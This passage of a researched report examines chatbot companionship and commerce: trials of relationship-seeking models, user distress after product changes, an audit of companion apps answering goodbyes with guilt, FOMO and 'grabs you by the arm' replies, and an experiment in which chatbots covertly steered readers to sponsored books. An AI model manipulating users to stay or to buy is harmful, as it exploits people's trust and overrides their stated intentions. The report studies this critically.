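People who discussed personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only a single session, the personal group was no worse off and the political group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit rather than direct harm. This part of the evidence is weak because it compares the two trials. The political group's estimated advantage (0.09) is also almost at the bottom of its confidence interval (0.08 to 0.25), so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

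Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones, but this effect shrank over the month. Someone who judged the chatbot by how she felt just after talking to it would have had some reason to keep using it, even though her health scores would not have improved.

After the month, participants who had used relationship-seeking models said AI assistants in general seemed more conscious, by 11 points. They were also more inclined, by 5 points, to think that AI really is conscious and has feelings, though most people still thought it wasn't. A single session didn't reliably shift that belief. Months with a warm companion may therefore influence how users answer questions about AI consciousness.

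### When the company changes the product

Unlike participants in the trials, users of commercial chatbots often don't know when their conversations will end. Their reactions to sudden changes are the most vivid evidence of attachment.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Chatbots that had flirted with users now replied, "let's change the subject". Many users described this as rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the old version.

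In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks around the update. Posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the share mentioning mental-health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. In 60 of them, users linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 they described losing it altogether.

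The researchers found no similar change at the same time the previous year, or after another Replika update. But the people who posted afterwards were not necessarily the same people who had posted before. Some may have joined because they were upset, which would make the posts more distressed on average even if regular members felt much the same.

In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, users of companion apps expected to mourn a damaged relationship more than a worse product. In one experiment, 320 users imagined an update to their companion. Those who imagined that it had become cold rated their expected mourning at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for those who imagined that it had not changed. The option to go back to the old version reduced the figure to 39. In another experiment, an upgrade that let the companion talk to thousands more people, and be in love with hundreds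 of them, also produced mourning, although users agreed that it was a technical improvement.

Users of a general-purpose assistant reacted similarly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a larger analysis of Reddit posts, conducted by De Freitas's team, in which the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% after this change and from 13% to 38% after Replika's. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after the protests, then announced in early 2026 that developers would lose access to it that February.

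Some protesters were grieving. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, about 17% of discussions were about model updates and loss. Others may have missed a tool that suited their work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 #keep4o posts, has separate categories for people who depend on a model for productivity or for decisions.

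After the suicide of a 14-year-old user, and under legal pressure, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November to protect children. It first limited them to two hours a day. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites later research in which some users found losing access highly distressing.

Do and colleagues compiled 30 such disruptions between February 2023 and May 2026. Half had a safety or legal reason. In 20 cases the company gave users no adequate warning, and in 22 it gave them no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations. For 19 events, the researchers compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before and the 14 days after, using software that recognises language typical of anxiety, depression and similar states. They also followed three unrelated forums to allow for general trends. Language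 associated with anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes, as did expressions of intense grief. Several of these increases were larger when the change removed something the relationship had depended on.

The results probably exaggerate how upsetting a typical change is. Except when users lost the companion completely, Do and colleagues included an event only if a negative reaction to it was documented, so they left out changes that nobody minded. Two weeks is also too short to show whether any harm lasts.

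How a relationship ends also seems to matter. In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities, users who thought a change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion, while those who chose to end the relationship themselves showed more closure. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, a warning before the end reduced feelings of loss, especially among the most attached participants. A company that has to restrict a companion for safety reasons can therefore reduce distress by announcing the change early and saying clearly whether it is final.

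### Attachment, addiction or neither

Psychologists often use "attachment" to mean something stricter than a felt bond. In John Bowlby's 1969 theory, an attachment figure serves four functions, all visible in a toddler at a playground. The child stays near her father, runs to him when she is hurt, explores further because he is there, and cries if he leaves.

Onour Impram and Attila Szabo led a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots with this definition. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but conclude that the studies don't show attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. To count as addicted, a person would have to lose control of the habit, let it displace other priorities,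 or continue despite real harm, so seeking reassurance from a chatbot every evening isn't enough on its own.

The trials by Kirk and colleagues don't establish attachment by the strict definition either. They measured sadness at parting and, to some extent, whether people wanted to bring their problems to the AI, but not whether having it made them bolder in the rest of their lives. The Reddit studies mainly provide evidence about loss, which is only one of the four functions of attachment.

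The review's conclusion is limited to what researchers have shown so far, and true attachment or addiction may still exist. The review included only twelve studies, and the selection was not exhaustive. The reviewers had lost the detailed records of their first search and had to recheck the included studies.

Other researchers think the comparison with addiction is justified. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* points out that chatbots share several features with activities known to be addictive, including constant availability, quick personal feedback and little social risk. These features make addiction plausible, but many harmless products also respond quickly and are always available.

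Users' own accounts are more direct evidence. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their chatbot use as addictive, and distinguished three types of addiction. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, explains that each type needs a different recovery strategy. In Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, some teenagers reported lost sleep, trouble at school and strained relationships. These are the kinds of harm the strict definition requires. But people who write about addiction online are not typical users, and existing depression may lead a teenager both to sleep badly and to talk to a chatbot all night.

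Whether the problem is called addiction or grief affects who is expected to act. Addiction implies that the user needs treatment, whereas a company that withdrew a product could have prevented some of the grief that followed. De Freitas told the *Harvard Gazette* that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them exposed to the company's decisions. This seems to describe most cases so far better than addiction does, though it doesn't rule out addiction in a minority.

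Better evidence on attachment would come from testing all four functions. Researchers could give users a mildly stressful task, then let them talk either to their own companion or to an unfamiliar chatbot of equal ability. If their own companion calmed them much more, the bond would be providing comfort that good replies alone do not. They could also follow users for several months to see whether they attempt more in the rest of their lives, such as applying for a job they had been afraid to pursue.

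*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes studying how well people adapt when they lose a particular chatbot companion. Difficulty adapting would be a distinct problem from ordinary grief if it predicted lasting distress or trouble in daily life beyond what the strength of the bond and general dependence on AI predict. The existing 15-item AI Attachment Scale, developed with 1,259 people, measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI, so researchers would need to add a measure of how people cope without the chatbot.

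Evidence of addiction would have to include failed attempts to stop. Researchers could ask heavy users to cut down, check their usage logs rather than rely on their memories, and have clinicians assess their sleep, work and mood before and after. A company that planned to retire a model could give everyone plenty of notice and randomly assign users different final dates. Comparing those who had lost the model with those who still had it would show how much distress the loss caused and for how long.

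## How companion apps respond when users try to leave

A company that sells a companion app may well gain if users keep chatting after they say goodbye, so it has a reason to care how its chatbot replies when someone types "good night". The researchers who ran the month-long British trial gained nothing if participants stayed longer.

### What an extra minute is worth

Companion apps earn money from advertising, in-app purchases and subscriptions. Longer conversations raise advertising revenue most directly, because they leave room for more adverts. They can also increase in-app purchases, since users who stay longer see more offers. Subscribers pay the same each month however much they chat, and the company pays for the computing power behind every reply. Extra conversation with subscribers therefore loses the company a little money unless it helps form a habit that makes them renew.

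According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), many companion apps report sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many of their users over time. That would make renewals a constant worry. Engaged users don't guarantee a profit, though. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In court filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company says it had "amassed a large and engaged user base" but could not generate enough cash, partly because of high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits.

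### The goodbye as a signal

Most apps get no warning before a user closes them, but someone who types "I should go to bed" to a companion app gives it a chance to respond before she leaves. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, De Freitas calls this a "voluntary signal" that a company that makes money from engagement will be tempted to use.

De Freitas and colleagues measured how often users say goodbye by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". The expressions appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008, 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness, and 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. The share exceeded half in the longest conversations, though part of that rise may occur simply because longer conversations contain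 more words. None of the datasets came from a big commercial companion app such as Replika, whose users may say goodbye more or less often.

### The audit of six apps

The researchers then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. The paper's abstract describes "1,200 real farewells", but the farewells were scripted and only the apps' replies were real.

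Two of the study's authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect (leaving hurts the chatbot) | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
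| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the earlier subject | 3.2% |

PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative in 59% of cases, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium features at the time, produced no manipulative replies. This is some evidence that the business model matters, but the other five apps don't show a clear pattern. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts, and Chai had the lowest rate of the five.

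The newest version of the paper gives an overall rate of manipulative replies of 37.4%, down from 43% in an earlier 2025 version. It doesn't explain the change, and its closing discussion still has the phrase "nearly half", apparently left over from the old figure. The lower figure is the one to use because the counts for each app add up to 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000, excluding Flourish. Across all six apps and 1,200 farewells, the rate is 31%.

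The older figure still appears in press coverage, sometimes garbled. Tangermann's *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You* correctly reports that five of the six apps used such tactics, but a caption above the article says that "almost half" of the most popular apps do. *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026), which summarizes an August 2026 talk by De Freitas, gives the figure as "over one-third" of replies.

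Some of the replies counted as manipulative could be read as ordinary politeness. A host might say "You're leaving already?" to a departing guest. Without the replies that used this tactic, the rate in the five apps would drop from 37% to about 25%, which is still high. Other replies, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", are harder to read as innocent.

### What happened after the goodbye

The audit used simulated users, so it couldn't measure whether the tactics work. To find out, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,458 American adults in total (the abstract says 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The researchers then told them to choose and send a farewell message, after which they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative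 messages taken from the audit. The table shows what people did next, on average.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 |

All five messages kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The much-quoted finding that manipulation raised engagement "up to 14×" is based on the number of messages people sent. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 more messages, against 0.23 in the control group. That is nearly 16 times as many, so the 14 seems to describe the increase. This tactic was the most effective, and it added about three and a half short messages and 82 seconds. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone in the control group wrote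 again. Responses also varied widely, with many people leaving quickly and some staying for several minutes.

The comparison probably makes the tactics look more effective than they are. "I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" ends a conversation, while the manipulative messages all leave the user something to answer. The missing-out message mentions a remark without making it, so the user has to write back to hear it. A third kind of reply, friendly but with a harmless question about the user's plans for tomorrow, would have shown how much of the effect came from the manipulation and how much from having something to respond to. The participants also said goodbye only because they were instructed to, and people who need to be somewhere else might behave differently.

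### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or keen to continue they had felt when Jessie's reply appeared. The researchers then estimated how much of the extra engagement each feeling explained. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after the missing-out message. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which fits people who send a quick complaint and leave. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained a significant amount. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the absence of enjoyment makes the tactics manipulative rather than merely entertaining.

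The second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the missing-out message, after either five or fifteen minutes of chat. The message worked equally well after both, so it doesn't require much of a bond. Curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds and about a quarter of an extra message. That is less than a tenth of the total effect, if the total was as large as in the first experiment. The paper also attributes the extra words to curiosity, but those estimates are indistinguishable from zero.

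Politeness may explain some of the rest. The study examined 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which people had written again after Jessie's manipulative message. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person, replying to a message in which Jessie grabbed their arm, offered to come back "maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others pushed back, with replies like "Are you threatening me?" All of them knew Jessie was an AI companion, so these are further examples of people applying the rules of human conversation to a machine, as Nass and Reeves would have predicted.

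### What the tactics cost the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company and read a user's goodbye and the chatbot's reply. They rated on 100-point scales how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, and whether the company deserved to be sued.

| Chatbot's reply | Would stop using it | Would criticise it | Deserves to be sued |
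|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 | 37 |

These are stated intentions about an imaginary product, and people who say they would delete an app often don't. The order of the results is still informative. Clinging and grabbing put people off, whereas the missing-out message, which had held people the longest, did the company no measurable harm. A firm that used this table only to increase profit would drop the needy messages and keep the teasing ones. De Freitas came close to giving that advice when he told the Harvard Gazette that companies should consider whether to keep using the tactics, or perhaps use "only some of them rather than others".

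*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) quotes De Freitas as saying in an interview that people are not very good at detecting the missing-out tactic. In his own data, however, participants rated that message as significantly more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the company. The talk summary from the HBS AI Institute adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity, so noticing the tactic seems to offer some protection.

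### Did anyone intend it?

De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" the moment when users say goodbye. The audit doesn't show this, because it recorded what the apps produced but not why. At least three explanations are possible, and each may be true of some apps.

The developer may have intended these replies. It could have instructed the model, as part of a character's setup, to keep users talking, or tested several kinds of farewell and kept the one that held people longest. The replies appeared after only four exchanges, which shows that they are part of the app's default behaviour. This is consistent with a deliberate choice, but defaults can also arise by accident.

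A companion app's model may have learned to prolong goodbyes in training, as it learns other human-like cues. People draw out their goodbyes, so its training text will contain many replies like "so soon?" Post-training may have strengthened the habit, even if nobody wrote instructions about farewells.

The chatbot may instead be playing a character. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and at least on Character.AI, users create the characters. A user who writes a possessive boyfriend presumably wants him to object when she leaves, and the line about grabbing the user's arm is written like a stage direction. Character Technologies also calls its product an "AI entertainment platform" in the filings quoted by Bot Mutiny. This explanation fits Replika less well, because Replika offers a single supportive companion and still produced manipulative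 replies 31% of the time.

Flourish shows that a company can avoid the behaviour. In one sense, that makes the other companies responsible for it, whatever its origin, but it doesn't prove that they planned it. The paper leaves open whether the behaviour comes from instructions or from training, and whether designers know how common it is. Mark Meador, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), expressed similar uncertainty about chatbots' harmful behaviour more generally, writing in September 2025 that the answers to whether and why it occurs are "far from clear".

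To narrow down the cause of these replies, outside researchers could send the same goodbye to one model with and without a character's instructions. Only a company's internal records would show whether it had compared different replies and chosen the one that best kept users from leaving.

"I need you" has the same effect on a user whether a product manager's decision or a statistical pattern in the model produced it, and it can exploit a weakness even if nobody meant it to. Intent can still matter a great deal to a court deciding on penalties. A company that has read the audit and changes nothing can no longer claim ignorance, because it is now choosing to keep the behaviour.

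### Is staying longer a harm?

Eighty-two seconds is a short delay, and friends can keep each other talking for longer than that after saying goodbye. The researchers reported no loss of sleep or money in the experiments. The case for harm rests partly on the principle that people should be able to leave when they say they are leaving. The researchers call the tactics a dark pattern, meaning a design that benefits the seller by leading users to act against their own intentions. In the conversations they read, three-quarters of the users were still trying to leave.

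A user who loses 82 seconds each night when saying good night to a companion would lose about eight hours in a year, if the effect never wore off. It might well wear off, because the tenth promise of "one more thing" is less intriguing than the first. It might also grow. Guilt had no effect on people who had known Jessie for 15 minutes, but a user who has confided in the same companion for a year may find "please don't leave" much harder to refuse. The extra time may also do more harm to an isolated person, or to a teenager at one in the morning, than to a paid volunteer in the afternoon. De Freitas and colleagues call for research on adolescents and on repeated exposure. Until someone does that research, the experiments show an effect on behaviour and only a plausible route to harm.

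### Regulators and courts

American regulators have asked about these tactics but have not yet ruled on them. On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies with companion-style chatbots to hand over information. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the orders cover how the companies make money, measure engagement, and design and approve characters. Such information could settle the question of intent. But the orders are part of a market study, not an enforcement action, and the FTC had apparently published no findings from the study by early December 2026.

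Lawsuits against companion apps have mostly concerned children and much graver harms than an app delaying a user's exit. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a 2024 suit over a boy's suicide alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, and the suit prompted several states to investigate. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. The settlements left no judgment on whether emotional manipulation by a chatbot is unlawful.

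Kentucky's case against Character Technologies and its founders comes closest to raising that issue. The complaint, dated 8 January 2026, alleges that the product encourages "isolation, and psychological manipulation" as well as suicide and self-injury. It seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation, so what the company knew and intended could affect what it pays. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found no ruling on the allegations. A less redacted version of the complaint, made public in October, describes chatbots that encouraged users to starve themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, couldn't reproduce this behaviour and notes that the company has since added safety measures. Eight states also sued OpenAI that month over the effects on children of ChatGPT, a general-purpose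 assistant, as Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports.

Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million under data protection law rather than rules on manipulation, partly for failings in its age checks. The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative techniques, and De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewell tactics fit its description. But the prohibition applies only where a technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and a minute and a half of unwanted chat would be weak evidence of such harm. American state legislators have introduced hundreds of chatbot bills, most of them about disclosure rather than manipulative design, according to Karpas.

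The companies have responded publicly with general statements about safety. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), which announced the bankruptcy, the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and promised to maintain "a safe and engaging experience", but did not discuss how its characters respond when users say goodbye. On 2 December it announced a buyer for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Its chief executive said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the new owner was committed to the same safety standards.

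The sale of Character.AI's app and ongoing business includes 21 million user accounts. In October, forty attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case, pointing out that Character.AI had adopted its limits on minors voluntarily, so a new owner could reverse them. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that state regulators were still pushing back ahead of a court hearing in December.

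## How chatbots steer what people buy

A company can also earn money from what its chatbot recommends, even without a companion app or a long conversation. Suppose a man asks a shopping chatbot for a thriller to read on a flight, and a publisher has paid to promote one of its titles. The chatbot may give him advice and an advertisement in the same sentence.

### How a sponsored recommendation enters a conversation

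Developers can start steering a shopper before he types anything. They give the chatbot's model written instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally don't see, and they can use it to tell the model to favour sponsored books. When the shopper asks about books, the app searches a catalogue and passes the model a shortlist with the sponsored title marked. The shortlist already narrows his choice, since he is unlikely to buy a book he never hears about.

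The model then describes the books, and it can make one sound gripping and another merely competent without writing anything false. It can also adapt the pitch to him. If he has mentioned a holiday in Norway, it can present the sponsored thriller as ideal for someone who likes long winters. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI can influence people much more than a fixed advertisement can, because it can respond to their questions and doubts.

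Past conversations give chatbots more information to use in steering purchases. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) points out that even a request for quick weeknight recipes could identify someone as a working parent, and that a full chat history could produce a very detailed profile.

People can scroll past an ordinary web advertisement or install software that blocks it. Neither works when the advertisement is part of the advice.

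### Advertising in today's assistants

ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026, but OpenAI promises to keep them out of the answers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company labels each ad as sponsored, separates it from the answer and shows ads only to adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad but can't read anyone's chats. At launch, OpenAI ruled out showing ads to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. People on the free plan can turn ads off, but then get fewer messages a day.

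EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT selects ads. One system searches for ads that fit the conversation, and a language model nominates candidates. After checks on relevance and policy, an auction picks the winner and sets the price. The ad appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model. All of this runs on code separate from the model that answers the user.

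OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls the ad auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", and suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. In the textbook version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If one hotel bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, the results are 2.0 and 2.4, so the second hotel wins. It pays only what it needed to bid to match its rival, 2.0 divided by 0.8, or $2.50. The higher bid therefore doesn't always win, but OpenAI earns more when its system predicts well what a user might want.

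OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. In August, the company reported advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By late October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI says its measures of users' trust have stayed strong, but its announcements give no figures.

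Some advertising is also becoming conversational. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad chat with an AI agent sponsored by the business. 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reports that the test involves some American advertisers, and that OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversation. The user has chosen to talk to a seller, but unlike a banner ad, the agent can respond to what the user says.

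Google shows ads alongside the results in AI Mode, its conversational search service, and promises to label them clearly. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reports that in October Google extended the ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. The Gemini app may carry ads too, since Google DeepMind is looking for a director of engineering to work on them. According to Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, the plan is to pick relevant ads by drawing on more than one message in a conversation.

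In 2023, Microsoft began running ads in Bing Chat, now called Copilot. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, also shows ads. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, so a chat can influence what someone buys even if it contains no ads.

### Two thousand readers choose an e-book

OpenAI's rules forbid advertisers to influence ChatGPT's answers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what could happen without such a rule. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. (The researchers later had to send its price in cash instead, but nobody knew that during the experiment.)

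Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running one of five models, three American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). For each request, the chatbot received the five best-matching books, and the researchers' software randomly marked one of them as sponsored. On the search page, the software marked two of every ten results. Someone choosing at random would therefore pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

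The shop had five versions. The search page listed sponsored books first, without a label. One chatbot also showed them first but described every book neutrally. A second had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. A third had the same instructions, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored". The last had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

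| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The persuasive chatbot led about a third of participants to choose a sponsored book they would not have chosen with the neutral chatbot. The five models did not differ reliably in this effect, so the ability seems common to leading models.

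The much-quoted claim that persuasion "nearly triples" the rate compares a persuasive chatbot with a search page that had no sales copy. Putting sponsored books at the top of that page had almost no effect, since 22.4% is statistically indistinguishable from blind choice. If the page had printed an enthusiastic paragraph beside each sponsored book and a dull line beside the others, it might have sold many more of the sponsored ones. The experiment shows that persuasive text works much better than position alone, but not how much of the effect depends on having a conversation.

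### Praise for one book, faint praise for the rest

Salvi and colleagues also used three newer models to check what the chatbots wrote for eleven tactics, counting a tactic only if all three models found it. The openly persuasive chatbot used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and hardly ever for the others, a gap of 96 percentage points. With sponsored books, it was also much more likely to say that the book suited the reader's tastes (a gap of 65 points) and to make claims about the book's reputation that the catalogue couldn't confirm (43 points). Plainly false claims were rare (a gap of 3 points).

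Chatbots often attached caveats to books without a sponsor or described them flatly, giving no reason to read them. Of all the tactics, these two had the strongest statistical association with choosing the sponsored book, ahead of personalisation. Superlatives had no clear association, but chatbots used them so often that the analysis had little to compare them with. The researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, so readers who were easy to persuade may also have prompted the chatbot to use more of them.

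A chatbot told to hide its intent used most of these tactics less. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer than those of other books, compared with 67 for the openly persuasive version, and it gave flat descriptions to far fewer of the books that weren't sponsored. This made it less effective, but people still chose sponsored books twice as often as they would have by chance.

### What people noticed

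After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who had were asked which books the system favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero.

With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% of people noticed something, but the books they named were sponsored 80.1% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives the score of 17.9%. When the chatbot hid its intent, the share who noticed fell to 14.6%. The very low scores in the first two rows of the table are less worrying, because those versions did little steering to notice.

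The label raised the detection score to 35.1%, which still seems low for people who had read a warning and were shown books marked "Sponsored". Some may have overlooked the label. Others may have seen it but reported no bias because they didn't consider open advertising a form of bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's advice.

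### What a "Sponsored" label can do

The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label, a difference the researchers report as not significant. Their margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so the label may still have helped somewhat. The comparison is a little weaker than one within a single randomised trial, because they ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants. Even so, the label clearly fell far short of cancelling out the persuasion, since more than half of those who saw it chose a sponsored book.

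The way the chatbots persuaded people may explain this. A label identifies the book the seller is promoting, but it doesn't flag the lukewarm sentence about the other four. A reader can discount the praise for the promoted book and still think the others are dull. In some conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

A label can identify ChatGPT's current ads more easily, because they appear in a separate box below the answer, which OpenAI says advertisers don't influence. Salvi and colleagues recommend a similar separation between a chatbot's recommendations and its owner's commercial aims. They also propose independent audits of system prompts, because outsiders can't confirm such a separation by reading answers. Sponsored Agents are closer to the labelled version of the experiment, though people who click on a hotel's ad probably expect its agent to recommend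 that hotel.

### One dollar or the book

To find out whether people wanted the books they had chosen, the researchers let them trade the book for a $1 bonus. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the version of the shop. There were no reliable differences between versions, so people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as attached to their choices as everyone else.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created "genuine conviction", but their test set a low standard for it. More than 60% of participants took $1 over a book that cost several dollars, and in a pilot almost everyone took $2 over the book. The result shows that persuaded readers liked their books no less than other readers did, but most readers in every group didn't care much about them.

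The researchers then told participants about the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points among search users, 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and about 5 points with each of the three persuasive ones. Because so few people had kept their book in the first place, a drop of 5 points means that at least one in eight of them changed their minds. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, who seem to have learned something new from hearing that the study was about manipulation.

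The experiment provides little evidence of how much such steering would harm customers. Each sponsored book was picked at random from the five that best matched the reader's request, so a persuaded reader usually got a book about as suitable as the alternatives. A real seller might promote whatever earns the most, which could be worse for the customer. It might also promote the product most likely to appeal to each person, which Salvi and colleagues expect would make persuasion even more effective. Participants also weren't spending their own money, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas a careful buyer of a laptop or a pension would check other sources.

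### Ads in everyday advice

Most people don't open a chatbot to shop, and an ad may be harder to spot in an answer about something else. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use one of three chatbots for everyday tasks. One chatbot had no ads. The other two worked personalised ads into their answers, but only one labelled them. When someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, the chatbots with ads would suggest a particular calorie-counting app.

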